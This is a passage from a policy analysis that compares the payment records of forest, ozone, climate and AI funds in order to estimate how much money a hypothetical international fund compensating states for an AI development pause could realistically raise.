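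Those countries could receive up to $4 per hectare a year. They would lose $400 or $800 for each hectare cleared, and would get nothing if they cleared 0.5 percent or more of their forest in a year. A country with 100 million hectares of forest could earn $400 million a year. If it cleared 250,000 hectares, or 0.25 percent, it would lose $100 million at the lower rate or $200 million at the higher one. The deterrent therefore comes mainly from the penalty, which is at least 100 times the yearly payment per hectare.

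The payments also depend on investment returns. To distribute $4 billion a year from $125 billion, the fund must earn 3.2 percentage points more than it pays its lenders. If returns are one point lower, the fund has $1.25 billion less to distribute, almost a third of the payments. reddmonitor warns in *The Tropical Forest Forever Facility has raised just over US$2 billion* that losses on emerging market assets could eliminate the forest payments and leave public lenders to cover private investors' losses. A country could therefore protect its forest and still go unpaid after a bad year in the bond market, which is a weakness in a scheme meant to provide reliable income.

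Brazil has already lowered its target. Officials now hope to raise $10 billion from sponsors and $40 billion from private investors, according to Mongabay's *Brazil's forest fund faces a slow takeoff at COP30 despite initial support* (2025). If payments shrink in proportion to the fund, they would fall from $4 a hectare to $1.60.

At the Antalya conference in November 2026, Brazil's environment minister said the fund had mobilised $7.8 billion, according to Carbon Brief's *Forest funding pledges fall short* (2026). That is 78 percent of the target for the end of 2026 and 31 percent of the original $25 billion. The main offers came with a variety of conditions:

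| Sponsor | Announced | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Up to $3 billion | Loan, if the fund reaches $10 billion by the end of 2026 |
| Germany | $1.15 billion | Over 10 years |
| Brazil | $1 billion | Not yet contributed |
| Indonesia | $1 billion | After Brazil contributes |
| Britain | £400 million | Loan |
| France | $500 million | |
| Netherlands | Up to $500 million | Over 10 years, with conditions |

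The gap is larger than the $2.2 billion these totals imply. *Q&A Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF)* (2026), from Norway's Ministry of Climate and Environment, states that Norway will provide no more than 20 percent of the total. At $10 billion, Norway would provide at most $2 billion, so the other sponsors would have to provide $8 billion. They have offered $4.8 billion, which leaves them $3.2 billion short. Norway would lend its full $3 billion only if the total reached $15 billion.

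Several sponsors' contributions also depend on other sponsors. Indonesia's depends on Brazil's, and Norway's depends on contributions from all the others. According to EconoTimes' *Tropical Forest Forever Facility Faces $2.1 Billion Commitment Gap for 2026 Goal* (2026), the Dutch government expects to finish its own process around the middle of 2027. That is about six months after Norway's deadline. Norway could accept an unsigned Dutch offer as sufficient or extend the deadline, but it doesn't have to do either.

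Such conditions give each government some assurance that it won't be paying alone, but they can also leave every government waiting for the others. New money in Antalya came to only $88 million, all of it from philanthropies. Brazilian politics added to the uncertainty. *The Clock is Ticking for TFFF* (2026), by Global Forest Coalition, a campaign group that opposes the scheme, argues that the scheme would have collapsed if Lula had lost that autumn's election. Indonesia said it had been waiting for the result.

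No country has received a payment yet, and the first could come in 2028. Most sponsors have promised to lend money rather than give it. Norway, for instance, would pay out its loan gradually until 2035 and expects repayment by 2075.

### How the ozone fund shares out its bill

Governments created the Multilateral Fund in 1990 under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and aerosol sprays. India and China had declined to join the treaty without financial help. The fund pays developing countries' costs of complying, and rich countries have contributed roughly $5 billion to it since 1991.

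Every three years, governments negotiate the total and then divide it according to the scale that the UN uses for its own budget:

$$C_i = R \times \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

Here *C*ᵢ is what donor *i* owes, *R* is the new money that all donors must supply, *u*ᵢ is the donor's percentage of the UN budget, and the sum covers all the donors. If a country pays 8 percent of the UN budget and the donors together pay 80 percent, it owes a tenth of the new money. A separate rule caps any one country's share at 22 percent, which in practice protects the United States.

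The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", the extra cost of complying with the treaty minus any savings. A refrigerator factory that stops using CFCs might spend $1.5 million on new equipment, $100,000 on training and $200,000 on more expensive chemicals during the changeover, and save $300,000 from more efficient machines. Its incremental cost is $1.5 million. If investors from a rich country own 40 percent of the factory, the fund pays only 60 percent of that cost, or $900,000.

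The fund can cover the cost of retiring a plant early or leaving it idle, so it has sometimes paid countries directly to stop production. In 1999 it agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC production over about a decade, in yearly instalments that depended on independent checks. In 2013 it approved up to $385 million for China to stop making a later generation of the chemicals. These agreements are probably the closest existing model for paying a country to shut down an industry. They worked partly because the factories were easy to count and other chemicals could do the same job.

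A committee with equal numbers of donor and recipient countries approves the spending. Most decisions that go to a vote need a majority of each group, so neither can set the costs alone. The committee refused to pay for factories that began using the first group of chemicals after July 1995, to stop companies from building factories just to collect compensation.

### What the ozone fund collected

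The fund had payment problems in its early years. Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VIII*, a status note from 1996, lists contributions that donors still owed:

| Years | Unpaid ($ million) | Unpaid share | Delivery ratio (paid in) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1993 | 29.5 | 12.3 percent | 0.88 |
| 1994–1995 | 35.3 | 11.9 percent | 0.88 |
| 1996 | 86.4 | 56.8 percent | 0.43 |
| All years | 151.1 | 22.0 percent | 0.78 |

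The ratio for 1996 is low mostly because that year's payments were still coming in. The older debts were more serious, because the fund expected to receive only $1.4 million of the $64.7 million still owed for 1991 to 1995. Former communist countries, especially Russia, owed much of that money, and their economies had collapsed soon after the fund began. If all the expected payments had arrived, the ratio for the whole period would have risen to 0.88. Donors paid a larger share in later rounds, and they have paid more than 90 percent of the fund's lifetime assessments.

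The fund can have a high delivery ratio and still receive less money than its recipients need. The treaty's expert panel estimated the need for 2027 to 2029 at $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which serves the treaty. In Kigali in November 2026, governments agreed on $695 million, or 41 to 58 percent of the estimated need. Only $360 million of that is new money. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates thought the package was too small.

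The other $335 million is unspent money from earlier rounds. Donors can reasonably ask why they should add much to a fund that has not used what it already has. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, called the underspending a missed opportunity and urged the fund to approve more projects in its *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025). Both complaints may be right, because slow spending in one round gives donors a reason to cut the next one.

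### Why the ozone fund did better

The small size of the contributions helped, because a finance ministry can pay them without taking much from hospitals or defence. The new contributions for 2027 to 2029 average $120 million a year, about a thousandth of the $100 billion goal. At a 22 percent share, the United States would owe about $26 million a year.

But requests for small sums can fail too. Ecuador wanted about $277 million a year to leave the Yasuní oil in the ground. That is less than the $322 million a year in the ozone fund's record budget, which totals $965 million for 2024 to 2026. Donors could have afforded the Yasuní payments but chose not to make them.

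The fixed shares are the most obvious difference from the climate goals. Each government has a set figure that its parliament and other donors can check, and does not have to decide how much to give. But Russia did not pay its fixed share, while governments paid about 95 percent of their voluntary pledges to the Green Climate Fund's first two rounds. Fixed shares seem to matter more for getting every rich country to promise something than for making them pay. They also do not bind a hostile government. SEJ's *5 things to know about Trump's attacks on the Montreal Protocol* (2025) describes the Trump administration's 2025 proposal to end funding for the Montreal Protocol as part of a $437 million cut to international programmes. Congress approved the cut that July.

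Donors also had selfish reasons to pay. A thinner ozone layer causes skin cancer in rich countries as well as poor ones, and continued growth in developing countries' CFC use would eventually have cancelled out much of the donors' own effort. Companies in donor countries sold the replacement chemicals and equipment. Kevin Fay, who leads an American industry coalition, defended the funding in E&E News' *5 things to know about Trump's attacks on the Montreal Protocol*, saying it promotes American technology and jobs. Climate aid has few business supporters of this kind, although Japan's railway loans are a near exception.

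The treaty also bans trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it. A country that stayed out risked losing its supplies and its export markets, which helps explain why every state eventually joined. The ban puts no direct pressure on a member that is behind on its payments, so it does little to explain the delivery ratio.

Recipients had a better way to put pressure on donors. The treaty states that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations will depend on the financial help they receive. If donors stopped paying, those countries would have a strong argument for continuing to use the chemicals, which would harm the donors' own citizens. This pressure and the low cost seem to best explain the fund's record. But there is only one such fund, and all of these conditions were present from the start, so we cannot tell how well it would have done if one had been missing.

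### The cases compared

The delivery ratios below are based on money donors have paid, except for the TFFF, which has not yet paid forest countries. The coal figure covers only Indonesia and counts loans at face value.

| Case | Size | Type of contribution | Payment rule | Delivery ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yasuní-ITT, 2007–2013 | $3.6 billion sought, $116 million pledged | Voluntary | In advance, with a refund if Ecuador drilled | 0.11 of pledges |
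| Norway and Brazil, 2008–2015 | Up to $1 billion | Voluntary, mainly one donor | After deforestation fell | 1.0 |
| Norway and Indonesia, from 2010 | Up to $1 billion | Voluntary, one donor | Mostly after verified results | About 0.2 by 2024 |
| Coal partnerships, from 2021 | $44 billion | Voluntary, mostly loans and private money | Project by project | About 0.05 by early 2025 |
| TFFF, from 2025 | $7.8 billion announced, $10 billion sought by the end of 2026 | Voluntary, mostly loans | Yearly, per hectare of standing forest | 0 |
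| Multilateral Fund, from 1991 | About $5 billion so far | Assessed on the UN scale | Agreed incremental costs, often in instalments | 0.88 for 1991–1993, above 0.9 over its lifetime |

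## Estimating what an AI pause fund would raise

Three climate finance figures can serve as reference sizes for a hypothetical AI pause fund: the $0.8 billion that governments have pledged to the loss and damage fund, the roughly $30 billion in climate grants that developed countries provided in 2024, and the $300 billion a year that they have promised to help reach by 2035.

### Three sizes against the AI industry

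The Carnegie Endowment expects the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on AI computing clusters in 2026. The table compares each fund with that figure.

| Assumed pause fund | Climate yardstick | Share of the $670 billion | Equivalent spending time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.8 billion in total | Loss and damage fund | 0.1 percent | 11 hours |
| $30 billion a year | All climate grants | 4.5 percent | 16 days |
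| $300 billion a year | The new climate goal | 45 percent | 5 months |

These figures are orders of magnitude, not estimates of losses. A company that cannot build a training cluster loses the profit it expected but keeps the money it would have spent. Sales overstate losses for the same reason.

The smallest fund could not compensate any large AI company or chip-making state, but it could pay for supporting work, such as moving computers into monitored buildings or training inspectors. Some single investment plans are already larger than this fund. *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, lists Microsoft investments of $1.7 billion in Indonesia and $1.3 billion in Mexico. A pause need not cancel either one, because data centres could keep running existing models. But if Microsoft did cancel the Indonesian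 investment, Indonesia alone could claim twice what the loss and damage fund has raised.

A fund of $30 billion a year would be large relative to one narrow industry. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, sold about $37 billion of equipment and services in 2025, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had sales of about $122 billion. The fund could replace most of ASML's revenue or about a quarter of TSMC's. If it instead divided the money equally among 150 developing countries, each would get $200 million a year.

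The largest fund would exceed Nvidia's yearly revenue, which was about $216 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2026. (Adding up the three companies' sales would count some money twice, since Nvidia pays TSMC to make its chips.) The fund would still be less than half of what the American companies are spending on clusters.

Claims for lost growth could be larger than any of this. Velasco and colleagues cite a projection that the world AI market will reach $4.8 trillion by 2033. If a pause reduced that by a tenth, annual sales would be $480 billion lower. The United States and China attract about 65 percent of AI investment, and if losses were divided in the same proportions, the rest of the world would lose about $170 billion of sales a year. The $300 billion fund could cover that, but the $30 billion fund would cover less than a fifth of it. The one-tenth reduction was chosen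 for easy arithmetic, and claimants would very likely argue for a larger one.

### A $10 billion cash fund

If governments pledge $10 billion in cash to a pause fund and pay at the rate they have paid the loss and damage fund, the pause fund will hold about $5.5 billion roughly two and a half years after the first pledges. The Green Climate Fund is the basis for a second set of forecasts. It is closer in size to this hypothetical fund, as each of its rounds has raised about $10 billion.

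| Pattern of payment | Time since the first pledges | Paid in, from $10 billion pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and damage fund, November 2025 | 2 years | $4.4 billion |
| Loss and damage fund, April 2026 | Nearly 2½ years | $5.5 billion |
| Loss and damage fund, July 2026 | Just over 2½ years | $5.9 billion |
| Green Climate Fund, 2023 round, July 2026 | Nearly 3 years | $4.1 billion |
| Green Climate Fund, 2023 round, best possible result | At least 4 years | $7.0 billion |
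| Green Climate Fund, first two rounds | Eventually | $9.5 billion |

Both climate funds received about half of the pledged money in the first three years, but their results differ after that. Most governments that are slow to pay do pay eventually, so the long-run result depends mainly on whether a large donor cancels its pledge, as the United States and Britain did in the 2023 round.

Claimants should also expect a delay before money in the fund reaches them. After two and a half years, the loss and damage fund had not paid any country. On that timetable, a pause fund announced on the first day of a two-year halt would still be working out its procedures, and would have paid nothing, when training resumed.

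Both calculations start with $10 billion of pledges, and getting those pledges may be the hardest part. Developing countries asked for $100 billion a year for loss and damage and got pledges of less than 1 percent of that. Ecuador got pledges of about 3 percent of what it wanted for leaving the Yasuní oil in the ground. Donors to the ozone fund, who have a treaty obligation to pay, agreed in 2026 to a budget of roughly half of what experts said it needed. A forecast that applies a delivery ratio to the amount requested instead of the amount pledged will therefore be far too high.

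### A $100 billion promise with $22 billion in grants

Now suppose that rich countries promise $100 billion a year and count it the way the OECD counts climate finance. Suppose too that they keep the promise exactly. With the same mix as in 2024, each $100 billion would contain:

| Type of finance | Amount ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Grants | 22 |
| Public loans | 50 |
| Private investment mobilised | 22 |
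| Export credits | 3 |
| Other public finance, such as shares in companies | 2 |

(The amounts add up to 99 because of rounding.) The 2022 mix also gives $22 billion in grants. Grants may make up a smaller share of the $300 billion goal, because development banks are likely to supply more of it. In the favourable scenario for 2035, grants are about 12 percent of the total. A pause fund of $300 billion a year might therefore contain about $35 billion to $65 billion in grants. A group of states that needs $30 billion a year in cash would need a headline promise of at least about $140 billion, unless the promise is explicitly for grants.

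A pause fund would probably not attract the private investment shown in the table. Investors back a solar farm because it will generate electricity to sell, but a training run that never happens produces nothing to sell. Donors could count private money only if they changed the fund's purpose, for example to include financing data centres for permitted models. Those data centres might be good investments, but they would benefit the people who built and used them, not necessarily the people who lost income.

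### Why a loan is poor compensation

A development loan normally funds something that will earn the money to repay it, or at least improve the borrower's ability to repay. A loan that replaces lost income leaves the borrower with a debt and no new means of repaying it. Its value as compensation is only its grant equivalent.

To make up a state's loss of $100 million of income with the 20-year loan at 2 percent interest from the earlier example, the fund would have to lend about $247 million if the discount rate is 7 percent, or $513 million if it is 4 percent. Loans at market interest could not make up the loss, however large they were.

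Loans would work fairly well in one case, a two-year pause followed by a boom, as in Plan A. A chip-making state's income would mostly be delayed, and it could repay the loans from the boom. Under MIRI's plan, the halt could last for decades, and the state would have to repay from an industry that no longer existed. The same headline sum could therefore be adequate under Plan A but nearly worthless under MIRI's plan.

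### Which ratios can be combined

Applying every discount in the climate record to the $100 billion promise would give a meaningless figure of less than $4 billion. The discounts are 0.83 for the missed deadline, 0.22 for grants, 0.5 for money that was really new, 0.59 for money paid in, and 0.68 for inflation.

The 0.83 factor reflects a shortfall in private investment. The 0.22 factor already excludes private investment, so multiplying the two counts the shortfall twice. The 0.59 factor comes from pledges to one fund's bank account, whereas the OECD's total appears to record commitments to projects. The factor for new money measures something different, and the inflation factor covers 15 years.

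Ratios can be multiplied when each one starts from the quantity that the previous one produced:

$$D = P \times \frac{H}{P} \times \frac{G}{H} \times \frac{D}{G}$$

Here *P* is the amount promised, *H* the headline total that donors reach, *G* the grants within that total, and *D* the grants actually paid to recipients. If *P* is $100 billion and donors meet it exactly, *G* is $22 billion. The nearest available figure for the step from *G* to *D* is that payments of bilateral climate finance in 2024 were about 73 percent of that year's commitments, which would put *D* at about $16 billion. This last step is much less reliable than the first two because the 73 percent covers loans as well as grants, and some of a year's payments are for commitments made in earlier years.

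If a donor paid chip-making states through a pause fund by cutting its aid budget instead of providing new money, poor countries would be paying to compensate richer ones. When a donor relabels aid as climate finance, the money at least stays with developing countries as a group.

### Thirteen years is too long to wait

Rich countries met the $100 billion promise thirteen years after making it, which was two years late, though some money arrived throughout. A pause causes losses from the day its rules take effect. A dollar that arrives thirteen years later is worth 53 cents today at a discount rate of 5 percent, and 33 cents at 9 percent, which is closer to what a poorer government pays to borrow. A government facing an election in two years might place no value on that dollar.

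Climate finance also had a head start. The Center for Global Development's figures for 2018 imply that about $35 billion a year of comparable finance already existed in 2009. That annual total then grew by roughly $4.4 billion each year until 2020. A pause fund would start from zero. If it grew at the same pace, it would provide about $9 billion a year after two years, mostly as loans.

Donors could get money to a fund sooner by borrowing against their pledges. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) describes how this works for vaccines. Governments make legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years, the World Bank turns the pledges into bonds, and the vaccine alliance Gavi gets the proceeds from selling them immediately. The governments' payments then go to the bondholders. The method nearly doubled Gavi's funding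 in its first five years.

If donors to a pause fund pledged $1 billion a year for 15 years and investors accepted 4 percent interest, bonds backed by those pledges could raise about $11 billion at the start. This seems the most practical way to pay early. But it requires pledges that a later parliament cannot easily cancel, and voters might still be paying for a two-year pause more than a decade after it ended.

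### How AI funds have fared so far

Governments already have some experience of promising money for AI abroad, though to spread the technology. In September 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a global fund to help countries that have almost no computing power, data or trained staff. That month UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they asked only for "innovative voluntary financing options", according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, and stressed money from companies and philanthropy.

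The resulting UN report proposed a Global Fund for AI that would start with $1 billion to $3 billion in voluntary contributions. In February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion, the top of that range (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). In his speech, published by the United Nations, he said this was less than one percent of a single technology company's annual revenue. In July, he said he would soon present recommendations for the fund (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026).

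Little had changed by the time of the AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) describes the fund as something Guterres "has proposed" and mentions no pledges. The fund has no delivery ratio because there are apparently no pledges to deliver yet. It is also about to lose its main advocate, as Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

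Current AI, a non-profit organisation that finances open datasets and software, has done better. France, technology companies and foundations launched it in Paris in February 2025 with $400 million. The MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI* gives its target as $2.5 billion over five years. Seventeen months after the launch, total commitments were still a little over $400 million and the organisation had "just started spending", according to *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Current AI therefore had commitments for about 16 percent of its target, nearly all of them made at launch, after 28 percent of the five years had passed.

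It is unclear how much of the $400 million Current AI's backers have paid in. The MacArthur Foundation calls the money an investment, Velasco and colleagues call it an endowment, and Stanciuc calls it commitments. Still, Current AI began spending within a year and a half, faster than the loss and damage fund. It has a small group of founders and doesn't need the consent of a board that includes both donor and recipient governments.

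The largest and least certain announcement is a $60 billion fund for AI in Africa, which African leaders proposed at a summit in Kigali in April 2025. The UN report mentions it among recent initiatives and warns that several of them have no clear source of money. Rwanda and the Gates Foundation also announced a $7.5 million pledge for a centre to expand uses of AI in health, farming and education.

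The same governments can raise far more for AI at home. The UN report also lists the European Union's launch of €200 billion of AI investment, well over fifty times what Guterres wants for the whole world. Much of the European total is supposed to come from private investors who expect a profit, so the comparison is a little unfair. But a pause fund, like the Global Fund for AI, would seek money from many of the same governments while offering them no return and no local jobs.

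### What AI governance writers take from climate finance

Velasco and colleagues compared nine international funds to see what a fund for AI in poorer countries should copy. Four deal with climate or the environment: the Green Climate Fund, the Adaptation Fund, the Global Environment Facility and a scheme for moving away from coal. The researchers chose funds with very different purposes because they thought a feature shared by the successful ones would be more likely to carry over to AI.

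They recommend that donors refill the fund every three to five years, and that the fund be able to pay early and keep enough cash for 12 months of planned spending. They would limit each contributor to 20 percent of the votes. The causes of failure they name include capture by narrow interests and volatility from depending on a few donors.

The climate record strongly supports the warning about volatility, but the case for a large reserve is more mixed. A pause fund that paid out $2 billion a year would have to hold another $2 billion in reserve. This would protect recipients when a donor paid late, but it would also give donors an excuse to pay late. Donors to the ozone fund have just used $335 million of unspent money to reduce their contributions.

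Velasco and colleagues also hypothesize that a fund's design may matter more than its size, which looks doubtful for a pause fund. The Green Climate Fund had an established board, working procedures and plenty of projects when the United States cancelled $4 billion of its pledges. Good design can get money to recipients faster once the fund has received it, but seems to have much less influence over elections in donor countries.

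The UN report draws its main examples from health, including Gavi's bonds and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which releases money as countries reach agreed targets. This approach suits a pause because inspectors would already be checking whether each state obeyed the limits, and the fund could pay after each inspection a state passed. Norway's payments to Brazil also depended on results. The Global Fund, one of the most successful international funds, has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002, or about $2.8 billion a year. A pause fund of $30 billion a year would be about ten times as large.

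The report suggests a voluntary levy of 0.01 to 0.05 percent on technology companies' transactions, which could support only a small fund. At the higher rate, companies would have to apply the levy to $6 trillion of transactions to raise $3 billion. Raising $30 billion would require $60 trillion of transactions, about half of the world's yearly economic output.

### Reasons to expect more than the climate record

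People in donor countries would also benefit from a pause. If advanced AI could kill everyone, as MIRI believes, a payment that keeps another state from building it protects the donor's citizens too. Few climate payments benefit donors so directly. Payments to the ozone fund did, and donors have paid more than 90 percent of what they owed.

The Covid pandemic is the obvious test of what governments will pay for their own safety. They committed about $17 trillion within about 18 months, of which roughly $11 trillion was extra spending and tax relief and the rest was loans, guarantees and investments. Yet the main international effort to supply poorer countries with vaccines, tests and treatments raised only about $24 billion, or about 0.14% of the $17 trillion, although scientists kept warning that new variants could arise anywhere.

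But a rich country could vaccinate its own population without anyone's permission, whereas it cannot pause AI research in another country by acting only at home. It protects itself by paying states that would otherwise break the agreement. The Covid comparison is therefore too pessimistic for the few states able to build frontier models or the chips for them, though it seems about right for everyone else. Guterres said in Barbados that 111 of the countries at the UN's first AI governance dialogue in July had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. Such countries have a good moral claim to share in the benefits of AI, but little power to undermine a pause.

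A pause fund would also need fewer contributors than climate finance did. Two or three governments could agree on shares in a single meeting, and it would be easy to see if one of them failed to pay. But each default would also leave a larger gap in the fund. Suppose the United States pays a third of what it owes, as it did with its Green Climate Fund pledges, and everyone else pays 95 percent. If the American share of the fund is 22 percent, the fund collects 81 percent of the money it is owed. If the American share is half, it collects 64 percent. The American record suggests that the damage from default could outweigh the benefit of easier agreement.

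Supporters of a pause can point to the size of security budgets too. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2024, compared with about $212 billion of aid from rich countries. A fund of $30 billion a year would take 14 percent of that aid but only 1 percent of the military spending. But defence ministries spend most of their money on their own soldiers and suppliers, and would fight to keep it. Governments also fall behind on security pledges. In 2014 NATO members agreed to aim to spend 2 percent of GDP on defence within a decade, and about two-thirds of them had met that target by 2024.

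Using a defence budget this way has at least one good precedent. In 1991 the US Congress let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million to help the collapsing Soviet Union secure and dismantle its nuclear weapons. The money went to a recent enemy, and later governments continued the programme for years. But it paid for dismantling weapons, which costs far less than replacing an industry's income.

Donors can raise security money quickly, as they did for Ukraine. They committed roughly $260 billion in the first 17 months of Russia's full-scale invasion, or more than $180 billion a year, about six times the middle-sized pause fund. That total included loans and weapons as well as cash. The commitments also followed an invasion that voters could watch on television, and they depended on who governed. Congress held up about $61 billion of American aid for months before approving it in April 2024,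 and the Trump administration approved almost no new aid in 2025. European governments, which were closer to the danger, then increased theirs.

If a frightening AI accident came before a pause, the first year of payments might look more like aid to Ukraine than like climate finance. Without such an accident, a government would have to ask for wartime sums to prevent something its voters had never seen.

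### Reasons to expect less

A pause would reduce the income of the fund's largest contributors, whereas rich countries could pay for climate projects abroad without closing their own leading industry. The American government would lose tax revenue, and Congress would face demands from angry investors and laid-off construction workers at home before it faced any from Taiwan.

A pause would also save some companies money. The owners of today's best models could keep selling them without spending more to develop better ones, and no rival could overtake them by training a bigger model. A government could tax those protected profits and pass on the proceeds. This reasoning is plausible for companies that mostly sell access to models, but it doesn't apply to companies that build data centres or supply their chips. The tax would also be hard to pass while the industry was fearful and the market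 was falling.

An AI pause fund would probably be harder to defend to voters than climate grants, which go disproportionately to the poorest countries. Some of the fund's recipients would be rich, and others would be rivals of the donors. The states with the most power to undermine a pause include Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, none of which is poor. It is hard to imagine a British minister cutting hospital services to compensate Dutch shareholders, or Congress sending cash to China, which is even less likely.

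However, Friedman's criticism of Plan A implies that these states might prefer other terms to cash. A promise to buy a fixed number of chips each year for permitted uses would keep their factories open and give the buyer something in return. This argument is persuasive, and it suggests that the most important payments would be made outside a pause fund. The money left in the fund would be meant for countries with less leverage, which have the worst record of getting paid.

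The benefit of a pause would also be hard to see. Norway could check Brazil's results against satellite pictures of the forest, and the ozone fund could count closed factories. If a pause succeeds, the disaster it was meant to prevent does not happen, and after a few quiet years a finance minister might well ask what the money is buying. Inspectors could count chips and certify each year that a state had stayed within the limits, which would give parliament a result to review. But certification can't show that compliance was worth the money, and an opposition party that never believed in the danger could say it wasn't.

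### Adjusting the forecasts

These arguments raise the estimate for some funds and lower it for others, so applying a single correction to the climate ratios would be a mistake. A fund that pays a few states for verified restraint, backed by a few committed governments, could collect a larger share of its pledges than the loss and damage fund has. If $10 billion were pledged and no large donor cancelled, it might plausibly hold $6 billion to $8 billion after two and a half years. If the United States had pledged half of that $10 billion and then left without paying, the fund could collect at most $5 billion.

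Governments would have much less reason to pay into a fund that compensated every country for lost growth. Most recipients could not threaten the pause, estimates of the losses would rest on disputed forecasts, and the fund would compete with health, climate and refugee programs for shrinking aid budgets. The Green Climate Fund's rounds have raised about $2.5 billion a year, and the AIDS fund has paid out about $2.8 billion a year. A reasonable guess for a broad cash fund that governments take seriously is therefore $1 billion to $3 billion a year, which is more than the Global Fund for AI has raised so far.

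Donors would give $30 billion a year in grants only if they treated the pause as they treated the war in Ukraine, and kept doing so after the initial alarm had passed. A pledge of $300 billion a year is easier to imagine because governments could meet most of it with loans.
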